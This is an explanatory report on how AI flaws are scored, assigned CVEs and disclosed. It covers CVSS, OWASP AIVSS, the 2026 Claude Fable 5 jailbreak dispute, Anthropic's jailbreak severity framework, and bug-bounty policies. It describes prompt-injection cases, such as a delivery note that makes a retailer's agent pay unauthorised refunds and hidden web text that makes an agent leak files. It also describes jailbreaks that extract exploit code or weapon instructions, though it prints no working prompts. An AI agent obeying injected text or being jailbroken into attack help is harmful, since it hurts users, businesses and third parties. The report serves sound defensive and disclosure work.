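The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program assigns identifiers, such as CVE-2024-3303, to publicly known flaws so that people can tell when they are discussing the same one. Authorised organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) issue the identifiers, and many CNAs are companies that cover their own products. OpenAI (2025), which is a CNA, published its assignment policy on 20 November 2025.

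The policy covers technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, data or distributed software. It applies only to flaws found outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes. OpenAI generally issues identifiers for flaws in software it distributes but not for flaws on its own servers. The flaw must be exploitable and important, which rules out misconfigurations and fixes that only add a layer of defence. Jailbreaks, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and policy bypasses are out of scope.

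Applied to some invented findings, the policy would work roughly like this:

| Finding | CVE from OpenAI? |
|---|---|
| An outsider reports that a malicious file can run code through OpenAI's desktop app | Yes, if the flaw is exploitable and important |
| OpenAI's own testers find the same flaw first | Outside the policy |
| A server flaw exposes other people's conversations | Generally no |
| A jailbreak produces weapon instructions | No |
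| Hidden text on a web page makes an OpenAI agent leak its user's files | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because OpenAI's policy doesn't mention prompt injection. The leak compromises confidentiality, which brings it into scope, but it happens through the model's behaviour, which OpenAI puts out of scope. Under Microsoft's table, the damage would settle the matter.

OpenAI gives no reason for leaving out server-side flaws, but an obvious one is that customers have nothing to install, because OpenAI repairs its servers for everyone at once. The omission also leaves customers with no public record that they were exposed. ChatGPT Agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so flaws as serious as the two CAISI found in it would probably get no CVE identifier. A low CVE count is therefore weak evidence that a hosted AI product has had few flaws.

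OpenAI's decision does not have to be final. MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the CVE Program's secretariat, also acts as a "CNA of last resort". It can assign an identifier when a supplier has no CNA of its own, or after a valid dispute over an assignment decision in its part of the programme.

OpenAI calls the excluded problems "AI model safety vulnerabilities" and asks people to report them through other channels. It evidently accepts that they are vulnerabilities of some kind, so part of the disagreement is only about which channel should handle them.

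### CVE practice for AI flaws

According to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), a CVE Program working group had drafted a playbook by October 2025 on when flaws in AI products should get CVE identifiers. It covers prompt injection and deserialisation bugs, in which loading a model file runs code hidden in it. The working group told the board that the products built around AI models cause more of these problems than the models do. Board members wanted the guidance to distinguish vulnerabilities from weaknesses, which are general types of mistake, and from exploits, which are ways of using a flaw.

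CNAs have already issued identifiers for behaviour that crosses a security boundary. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's incident response centre, reproduces the record for CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in GitLab, where programmers store code and discuss problems with it. The flaw let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private discussion. The record lists the affected versions and the ones that fixed the flaw, so GitLab customers could see what to install. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) sorts entries from 2021 to 2025 into flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain, and adversarial attacks on AI, which include cases like this one.

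NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest argument for looking for vulnerabilities outside the model. It compares a model to a database. When an attacker extracts data through a badly written web form, the database has worked as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passed on the attacker's query. Before giving a model a CVE, NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is particular to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no. The possible exception is a deliberately poisoned model, because the bad weights are a specific file that users can identify and remove.

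On this view, the retailer is responsible for its refund flaw. The provider's model followed instructions in an email, as language models sometimes do, and the retailer connected it to a tool that pays refunds without checking the refund policy. Holding the retailer responsible assigns the repair to a party that can make it. But the provider also contributed to the problem, since a model that resisted more prompt injections would have paid out less often.

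The refund flaw would not need a CVE in any case, because nobody else runs the retailer's agent. An entry in the retailer's own register of flaws, with an owner and a deadline, would be enough. If the retailer sold the agent to other shops, those shops would need a public identifier to know which version to replace.

### Should a jailbreak count as a vulnerability?

People who would not count jailbreaks as vulnerabilities argue that models have no clear specification. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but people disagree about which requests are harmful, as Chouldechova and colleagues showed with the request for dating-app tips. NVIDIA adds that a jailbroken model is still applying its parameters as trained.

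One bad answer is also weak evidence, since the model might not give it again. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) argue that ordinary disclosure practice fits machine learning badly, partly because a reported issue has to meet a threshold of statistical validity. They add that concerns about bias and trustworthiness go beyond what security teams usually mean by a vulnerability.

One argument against assigning CVEs to jailbreaks is that a CVE tracks a discrete weakness that somebody can fix. All language models are open to jailbreaks, so NVIDIA thinks a CVE for jailbreaks in one model would only repeat what everyone knows. According to AI Frontiers, Google has given a related reason for excluding jailbreaks from its disclosure programme, saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

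In AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, argue the opposite. They say the misuse can be severe, citing reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with explosives and attacks. They also reject Google's claim about repairs, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

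Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in their taking jailbreaks seriously. Still, the evidence on repair partly supports his view. In June 2026, Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a filter that, by its own count, blocked one reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless requests and may not stop variations on the technique, so the repair was partial, as repairs to language models usually are.

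The complaint about specifications has also become weaker. Anthropic has published a detailed list of what the cybersecurity filters on its Claude Fable 5 model should stop. The list has four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
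| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

A tester can compare an answer with this list and decide whether a filter failed. Some cases are still hard to judge, because a request to attack a server may come from its owner or from a thief. Security teams face the same difficulty with access to ordinary systems, but they still treat break-ins as definable.

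NVIDIA argues that when a jailbreak succeeds, the application has failed to detect or limit hostile input. This is a good reason not to issue a CVE against a set of weights, but it does not excuse a developer from including jailbreaks in vulnerability management. ChatGPT and Claude are also applications, and their developers run the filters in them, so by NVIDIA's reasoning a jailbreak of either one is a flaw in the product that its developer can work on.

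Having someone responsible for rating a jailbreak, fixing it and testing again matters more than giving it a CVE identifier. Customers of a hosted model can do without the identifier because they can't install a patch themselves. They depend on the developer to respond, and outsiders who find a jailbreak need somewhere to report it.

### Scoring the refund with CVSS

Most security teams rate a flaw's severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score from 0 to 10. The current version, 4.0, comes from FIRST, an association of incident response teams. Intigriti, a bug bounty company, still considers CVSS the right tool for many AI security findings, but not for questions of AI safety.

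The base score depends on the answers to eleven questions. Five are about how hard the attack is, and six are about the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the flawed system and in any others the attack reaches. Each answer is a category, such as None, Low or High. FIRST's calculator places the combination of answers in one of 270 groups, which experts have compared for severity. It then looks up the group's score and lowers it slightly for milder combinations in the group. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, those from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and those of 9.0 or more are Critical.

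Suppose a plainly worded email makes the retailer's agent refund £80 on an order the policy excludes, and this works in about three attempts out of ten.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The attack arrives by email |
| Attack complexity | Low | The sender doesn't have to get round a particular defence |
| Attack requirements | None | The attack needs no unusual set-up at the retailer |
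| Privileges required | None | Anyone can write to the agent |
| User interaction | None | The agent pays without asking staff |
| Integrity | Low | The attacker causes false payments, but only up to the refund limit |
| Confidentiality and availability | None | Nothing leaks or stops working |
| Damage to other systems | None | The refund tool counts as part of the agent's system |

These answers give a score of 6.9, the highest in the Medium band. Another scorer could reasonably disagree with several of the answers, or the retailer could change how the agent works. The next table shows the score when a single answer changes.

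| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| The scorer counts the unreliable success as an attack requirement | 6.3 |
| The agent answers only customers who have logged in | 5.3 |
| A member of staff has to approve the refund | 5.1 |
| The scorer judges the possible loss to be serious, so integrity becomes High | 8.7 |

Whether the flaw scores 6.9 or 8.7 for severity depends on one person's opinion of what counts as a serious loss, and the difference could determine whether engineers fix it this week or next quarter.

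CVSS handles repeatability poorly. Its closest question, on attack requirements, covers attacks that may need several tries because they depend on timing. The question has only two answers, so an email that works nine times in ten can get the same score as one that works once in a thousand. Sending a thousand emails gives the retailer many more chances to notice the attack, though the difference may not matter much to a patient attacker.

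The agent's permissions affect the score only by changing how much damage an attack can do. If the retailer raised the refund limit from £100 to £5,000, the integrity rating would probably rise from Low to High, even though the email and the model were the same. Giving the agent a tool for changing delivery addresses would make the same injection more dangerous and the old score out of date. The model provider can't calculate the score for its customers because it doesn't know what their agents are allowed to do.

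The user interaction rating was designed for people and is based on whether a human victim has to do something, such as open a file. An agent opens its own email, so the rating is None for nearly every autonomous agent, whether it can only draft a reply or can move money. Lowering the score when staff must approve an agent's actions may also understate the severity, because Microsoft's red team often got past human approvers.

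CVSS has an optional field for recording whether attackers could automate an attack, but it doesn't affect the score. The score would be 6.9 whether the retailer lost £80 once or on every order it ships.

An organisation needs more than a severity score to decide what to fix first. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable made this point about CVE records. The organisation also needs to know whether attackers are using the flaw and whether they can reach it. The retailer could sensibly fix its 6.9 refund flaw before an 8.7 flaw on an internal server that no outsider can contact.

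### What OWASP's scoring system adds

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tries to fill some of these gaps for agents. The project released version 0.8 in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS still starts from CVSS, on the principle that an agent's abilities amplify an existing flaw.

Under OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, the scorer starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score and then rates ten "risk amplification factors". AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) lists autonomy, tool use, non-determinism and changing identities among the things the system takes into account. The calculation also includes a threat multiplier and a factor for existing mitigations. The result falls into a severity band, and OWASP's guide suggests using scores when deciding whether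 to release a product.

AIVSS would mainly help the retailer tell apart two agents that CVSS treats alike. If the same email also fooled a second agent that could only label an order "refund recommended", a scorer who marked integrity as Low for both agents would get a CVSS score of 6.9 for each. AIVSS would give more weight to the agent that pays refunds by itself, and could then count the refund limit as a mitigation.

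AIVSS also lists ten core risks for agents, which experts ranked from most to least severe. The first is tool misuse, which includes cases where an attacker manipulates an agent into using a legitimate tool harmfully, as in the refund example.

The extra factors also create problems. OWASP warns about ordinal scales, on which the numbers show order but not distance. A scorer might give 0 for no autonomy, 0.5 for some and 1 for full autonomy. Doing arithmetic on these scores means assuming that the two steps are equally dangerous, which nobody has shown. Autonomy may also be counted twice, because an agent that acts without staff already scores higher on CVSS's user interaction metric. Treating non-determinism as an amplifier is odd because, although it makes a flaw harder to test for, it also makes an attack less reliable.

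The retailer should probably use AIVSS scores only to rank its own findings until organisations have compared the scores with real attacks. It should also record which AIVSS version it used, since a later draft may score the same flaw differently.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Neither CVSS nor AIVSS was built to rate a jailbreak that helps someone attack a third party. The lack of an agreed scale for these jailbreaks became a public problem in June 2026.

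On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a few trusted partners. On 12 June, the US government issued an export control directive that required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes this as the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model.

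Both sides also agree that a jailbreak report prompted the directive, but they disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. On the evening of the directive, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor flaws that were already known. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

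Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account on 30 June. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's 12 June statement had not mentioned the exploit code. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work, which Fable 5's filters blocked as a precaution.

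The government's account is known mostly at second hand. CNAS reports that the administration attributed the jailbreak to a "highly credible trusted partner", that researchers at several other companies had apparently jailbroken the model too, and that the directive came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a repost of a press report, quotes officials as saying that they had first tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. These claims remain allegations. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that when the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his side had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", but this doesn't establish how serious the jailbreak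 was.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the reported output did little harm, but not such good evidence about the technique. The technique found easy bugs in one body of code but might have found much harder ones elsewhere, and weaker models' success on the easy bugs can't rule that out. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's special abilities, but outsiders would need the prompts and the full results to check. Anthropic also had a great deal of money at stake in the dispute it was judging.

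Outside groups have tested the safeguards as a whole. CNAS notes that, according to Fable 5's model card, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and FAR.AI found none in its July test. These accounts are compatible if the institute's jailbreak was narrow. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong, though this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion.

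CyberScoop expected the new filter to make defensive security work with Fable 5 even harder. It quoted a former Commerce Department official who said the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework

Anthropic concluded that developers and governments needed a common way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework in early July (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). Anthropic calls the framework an early draft.

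A scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output is at expert level, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
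| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different skills, the first hacking and the second using language models. For example, a jailbreak may require an expert prompter and still produce nothing beyond what a skilled hacker can already do.

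The scorer adds up the four scores to get a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. People may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include that the jailbreak has already revealed a dangerous new flaw in widely used software, that no fix is likely soon, or that the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with another open finding.

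Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find this flaw would have been serious before anyone knew about it. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour scores zero.

This relative measure makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, because blocking something that attackers can get elsewhere achieves little. But whenever a competitor releases a capable model with weak safeguards, the severity ratings of everyone else's jailbreaks fall. If all developers reasoned this way, each could cite the others as a reason not to hurry.

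Anthropic's defense in June also rested on capability gain. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the technique gave attackers nothing new, so it would presumably have been rated CJS-0. Officials who believed otherwise would have rated it higher. An agreed scale would have narrowed the argument to whether other available models could do the same thing, which a laboratory can test.

CNAS proposed slightly different axes a few days earlier. Universality, "unlocks" (how dangerous the released content is) and diffusion overlap with Anthropic's axes. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak keeps working beyond a single exchange, in long conversations and agent tasks. CJS has no separate axis for this. CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run the assessment. Under Anthropic's draft, developers can score jailbreaks of their own models, and they have a reason to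 score them low. AI Frontiers welcomes the framework but objects to developers grading themselves. It also wants similar scales for other catastrophic risks, because CJS covers only cyberattacks.

Severity levels are useful only if they guide action. For vulnerabilities in the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It has named no deadlines for the lower levels. Fortune (2026) reports that the plan also includes a shared response playbook.

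The retailer will have little direct use for CJS. An email that obtains an £80 refund doesn't give anyone a new ability to attack computers, and Anthropic puts fraud and scams outside the scope of its cybersecurity filters. The refund tool may be no less safe after the retailer's provider announces a CJS-4 jailbreak, and the email will still work three times in ten even if the provider announces that no serious jailbreaks are open.

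## How do outside researchers report flaws, and what happens to their reports?

Outsiders often find flaws that a company's own testers missed. Suppose a security researcher buys a kettle from the retailer, types a carefully worded sentence into the delivery-note box, and gets the support agent to pay a refund that the policy excludes. She could tell the retailer, publish the sentence, sell it, or keep collecting refunds. Coordinated disclosure is meant to make telling the retailer attractive. She reports the flaw privately to someone who can fix it, and both sides agree on when to make it public.

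### From report to publication

In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a different body from CAISI) issued guidance on this process with four other agencies from the US, Japan, the Netherlands and the UK. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) starts before anyone has found a flaw, with a public policy on where to send reports, what researchers may test and what the company will do in return. The rest of the process could go like this at the retailer:

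| Stage | CISA's advice | The delivery-note flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Ask for a summary or a demonstration of the flaw | The researcher sends the note's wording, her order number and the time of the refund |
| Acknowledgement | Reply within a set time, such as two to three business days | An engineer writes back the next day |
| Validation | Check that the flaw is real and rate the risk | The note works in 3 of 10 attempts on the retailer's test copy |
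| Embargo | Keep the flaw private for a stated or negotiated period | They agree on 60 days |
| Fix | Let the researcher check the repair, and look for similar flaws | She tries the note again, and engineers check the customer-name box too |
| Publication | Publish an advisory that anyone can read, and consider crediting the researcher | The retailer posts a short account that names her |

CISA advises companies to keep these reports separate from customer support, where staff may overlook them. The retailer has another reason to do so, because its AI agent reads the support inbox and a report that quotes the hostile delivery note could trigger the attack it describes.

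An embargo protects customers while engineers work on a fix, but CISA warns that a long one doesn't necessarily reduce the risk, because criminals may find the flaw independently. A leak also becomes more likely as more people learn about the flaw. CISA therefore wants companies to state their time limits in advance and adjust them with the researcher if a fix needs more testing.

CISA also discourages blanket non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) and "silent fixes", where a company repairs a flaw without telling anyone. Silent fixes are especially harmful for software that customers install, because customers may skip an update that seems unimportant. The retailer's customers have nothing to install, but they would still want to know if the agent had given out their addresses.

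If a company doesn't reply, or the flaw affects several companies, the researcher can ask a coordinator for help. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has put researchers in touch with software companies since 1988.

### When the flaw is a behaviour

One successful refund shows that the delivery note can work, but not how often. To estimate its success rate, the researcher has to repeat the attack, and each success takes real money from the retailer. Ordinary disclosure policies discourage repeated attacks. CISA suggests limiting researchers to the minimum exploitation needed to confirm a flaw, and it lists repeated access to a system among the activities a company might prohibit. The retailer should therefore offer researchers a test account where refunds pay out no real money, or state how many attempts they may make on the live agent.

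Some programmes require a minimum success rate. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent only if the attack works at least half the time. This saves its staff from investigating results they can't repeat, but it would exclude an attack like the delivery note, which works about three times in ten. An attacker using that note has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts and a 97% chance in ten. The threshold is also hard to apply with few trials. If an attack's true success rate is exactly 50%, a researcher who makes ten attempts will see fewer than five successes 38% of the time.

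The company also has to test the same system as the researcher. AI developers consulted for *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) wanted reports to include the model's version, how the researcher accessed it and where she was. The same model may behave differently on its maker's website, through the API and inside another company's product. Most reporting forms have a field for the model's name but not for these details. If the provider has changed the model since the report, the company may fail to reproduce a real flaw and may not know whether the change fixed it.

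The end of the embargo is also harder to set. A company can publish a software flaw once customers have had time to install a patch, but a repair to a model's behaviour may only make the attack work less often. If the embargo lasts until the flaw is fully fixed, it may never end. The retailer and the researcher would do better to agree on a publication date, and on which details to leave out if the attack still sometimes works then.

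### When several companies share the flaw

The delivery note worked because the retailer passed it unfiltered to the provider's model, which followed its instructions. The researcher may not know which model the agent uses, so she may be unable to warn the provider herself. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) recommends that companies in the retailer's position either forward relevant reports to their model provider or tell researchers which AI services they use.

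Many jailbreaks that work on one model also work on competing models. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting a shared flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. A researcher who reports it to only one company has to hope that the company will tell its competitors, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers do this.

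Telling every affected developer makes the embargo harder to keep. One developer may finish its fix in a week and want to publish, while another needs two months. If the first publishes details of the attack, criminals can try it on the second developer's system. But if everyone waits for the slowest, one developer can delay publication indefinitely. A coordinator can set a common date, but this works only if every developer respects it.

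### What AI companies' policies accept

In a 2026 USENIX Security conference paper, Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products, chosen from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm. They searched bug bounty platforms, the web, the companies' own sites and security.txt files, where websites give contact details for reporting flaws. They found 168 policies, some of which were little more than an email address.

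The researchers divided the policies into elements such as scope, rewards and safe harbour, and analysed the passages about AI in more detail. Two of them independently classified 100 of these passages and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement). The team also used archived pages to trace how the policies had changed.

A search of 264 companies found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. Another 40% ran bug bounties, 16% accepted reports under a published policy without paying for them, and the rest gave only a contact address. Only 18% of all the companies mentioned AI risks. The search may have missed a few channels, but researchers trying to report a flaw would probably have missed them too.

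The policies that did mention AI flaws treated them very differently:

| Type of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without proper authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

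These counts are too small for precise percentages, but they clearly show that companies accept a flaw more readily when they define it by the security rule it breaks than when they define it by an AI technique. The researcher with the kettle should therefore first report that a stranger can get money without authorization, then explain the prompt injection. Companies that excluded an AI flaw most often objected that it had no demonstrable security impact, that the model was behaving as expected or that nobody could reproduce the result consistently.

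Piao and colleagues classified the companies as proactive, silent or restrictive. The 46 proactive companies clarified how to report AI flaws. Nine of them actively encouraged such reports, 29 just added AI products or flaws to their ordinary policies, and eight sent AI issues to a separate channel that paid nothing. Another 115 companies were silent, meaning their policies didn't address AI, and the remaining 103 were restrictive.

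The "restrictive" label is somewhat misleading, since 96 of those companies had no reporting channel for any kind of flaw and only seven explicitly refused reports about AI. A start-up that never set up a security inbox may not have thought about it. Companies may also be willing to handle AI flaws that their policies don't mention. Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, had fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code, even though its policy didn't mention AI flaws.

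Companies' policies also lagged behind published research. Academics described an attack for copying models in 2016, but no company stated that it accepted reports of this attack until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Some companies may have accepted such reports earlier under general terms.

Piao and colleagues compared the companies' policies with 320 AI incidents and 260 academic papers. The policies and papers concentrated on technical attacks, but content problems such as toxic or false output made up 41% of the incidents. Only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The incident figures come largely from news stories, which probably cover offensive chatbots more often than server flaws that companies quietly repair.

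The study covers policy changes only up to August 2025, and some of the largest developers have opened new programmes since then.

### How the current programmes compare

| Programme | Scope | Reward | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Paid, with no amounts in the announcement | No terms in the announcement |
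| OpenAI's biological-risk campaigns | Biological-risk content in particular products, such as GPT-5 | Paid, for accepted applicants | NDA covering prompts, outputs, findings and communications |
| Anthropic's confidential bounty | Jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Paid, for accepted applicants | NDA that covers even fixed flaws, unless Anthropic consents |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak channel | Jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks | None | No NDA; researchers agree the timing of publication with Anthropic and may tell other affected companies |
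| Google's AI reward programme | Security flaws and three of Google's four categories of prompt attack | Paid, with more for important products | A route to publication |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Flaws in any company's AI system | Paid | 0DIN contacts the affected company, and there is a route to publication |

OpenAI launched the Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 for abuse and safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. Its hijacking category covers attacks that make an agent, such as ChatGPT Agent, leak its user's data or do something harmful. It was unclear how these attacks fit under the CVE policy that OpenAI published in 2025, but researchers can now report them through the bounty program. Reports of other harmful actions by an agent must show plausible and material harm. OpenAI may also pay for a flaw outside its listed categories if it leads directly to harm and has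 a discrete fix.

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public programme and gives the example of one that only produces rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine. It makes sense to reject trivial jailbreaks like that, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to one that helps someone make a weapon. OpenAI does find reports of serious jailbreaks useful, since it invites researchers to look for biological ones in private campaigns. But a researcher who finds one between campaigns, or whose application is rejected, can't report it that way.

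Google excludes jailbreaks from its reward programme because they are hard to fix and also, as Piao and colleagues report, because it considers that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. The second reason is sound for insults, which only the person who asked for them will see, but it is much weaker for instructions that the user could follow to hurt other people.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* notes that Google does not reward reports of hallucinations, and that it pays more for flaws in Google Search than in smaller products such as NotebookLM. Programmes generally pay at least as much for AI flaws as for ordinary ones. Of the 33 programmes that Piao and colleagues found with public reward information for AI flaws, 20 paid the same rates for both kinds, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

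Unlike the companies' own programmes, 0DIN accepts reports of flaws in anyone's AI system and acts as an intermediary. Its reporting form has ten fields, nine of them compulsory, compared with 53 in the form for ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI.

### The UK's advice on safeguard bypasses

*From bugs to bypasses*, a 2025 joint post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute, considers how far disclosure practices from ordinary security suit jailbreaks, which they call safeguard bypasses. It draws partly on the institute's experience judging Gray Swan's agent competition. Rowe writes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the two organisations distinguish bounty programmes, which pay for bypasses, from disclosure programmes.

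They advise companies to put mature security management in place before opening either kind, or staff may mishandle the reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists three further principles:

- Define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success.
- Review the safeguards internally and deal with the first weaknesses before launch.
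- Make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing them.

The retailer could apply the last principle by giving each conversation with the agent a reference number. A researcher could then quote the number instead of pasting in a long exchange, and an engineer could use it to look up the model version, the tool calls and the exact text the model received.

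Fixing early findings before opening a bounty also saves money. If simple rewordings still defeat a company's safeguards when the bounty opens, the company will pay outsiders for flaws its own staff could have found quickly, and serious reports will wait in a long queue. The NCSC and the institute warn that sorting reports can be expensive. The volume has grown since then, and participants at a CVE Program forum in July 2026 described the extra work that AI-assisted discovery was creating for people who check and fix flaws.

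The UK bodies also warn that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. They leave several questions open, including what incentives participants need, how public a programme should be and how to judge severity without knowing where people will use the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have since opened programmes that differ in how public they are.

### Secrecy, grading and missing channels

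In AI Frontiers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (August 2026) argue that current arrangements fail people who find serious jailbreaks. They say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

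They also tried the feedback buttons in Google's products. A user can mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal, but can't explain the method that produced it. This may be enough for an offensive answer, but a universal jailbreak could produce thousands of harmful answers, and Google's engineers would need to know the method to block it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object to the NDAs in OpenAI's and Anthropic's confidential programmes. Participants might never be able to discuss a jailbreak in public, even after the company has dealt with it. It is also unclear whether they are allowed to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it.

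Some secrecy makes sense because anyone who reads about a working jailbreak on social media can use it until the developer responds, and perhaps for longer on other companies' models. The danger is greatest for models that people have downloaded, because the developer can't update those copies. Publishing the outputs may also be dangerous, since complete instructions for a weapon remain useful after the developer blocks the jailbreak that produced them.

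These reasons justify keeping the prompts and the harmful answers confidential, but not stopping a researcher from privately telling a second developer or from announcing a year later that a flaw existed and how long the repair took. Anthropic's cyber channel permits both private warnings and coordinated publication, so at least one developer considers such terms workable for some dangerous jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened the channel because of the government's action against Fable 5, not because cyber jailbreaks are less dangerous than biological ones.

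Strict secrecy can also drive researchers away. Some will publish at once to get attention or force a quick fix. Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher without a well-paid legitimate channel might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Some users of the Hacker News forum criticised the NDA for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biological bounty, and one with relevant interests called it "a lot to ask", but these comments can't show how many skilled people have stayed away.

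The third complaint is that companies grade reports on their own models. Anthropic's draft severity framework also allows this, but it is public, whereas researchers in the confidential programmes can't see the grading criteria.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging reports, because a record of a known risk could later help someone prove negligence. This is plausible, but they don't show that it explains any particular company's failure to reply. A company might also fail to reply because it has too many reports to handle, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference.

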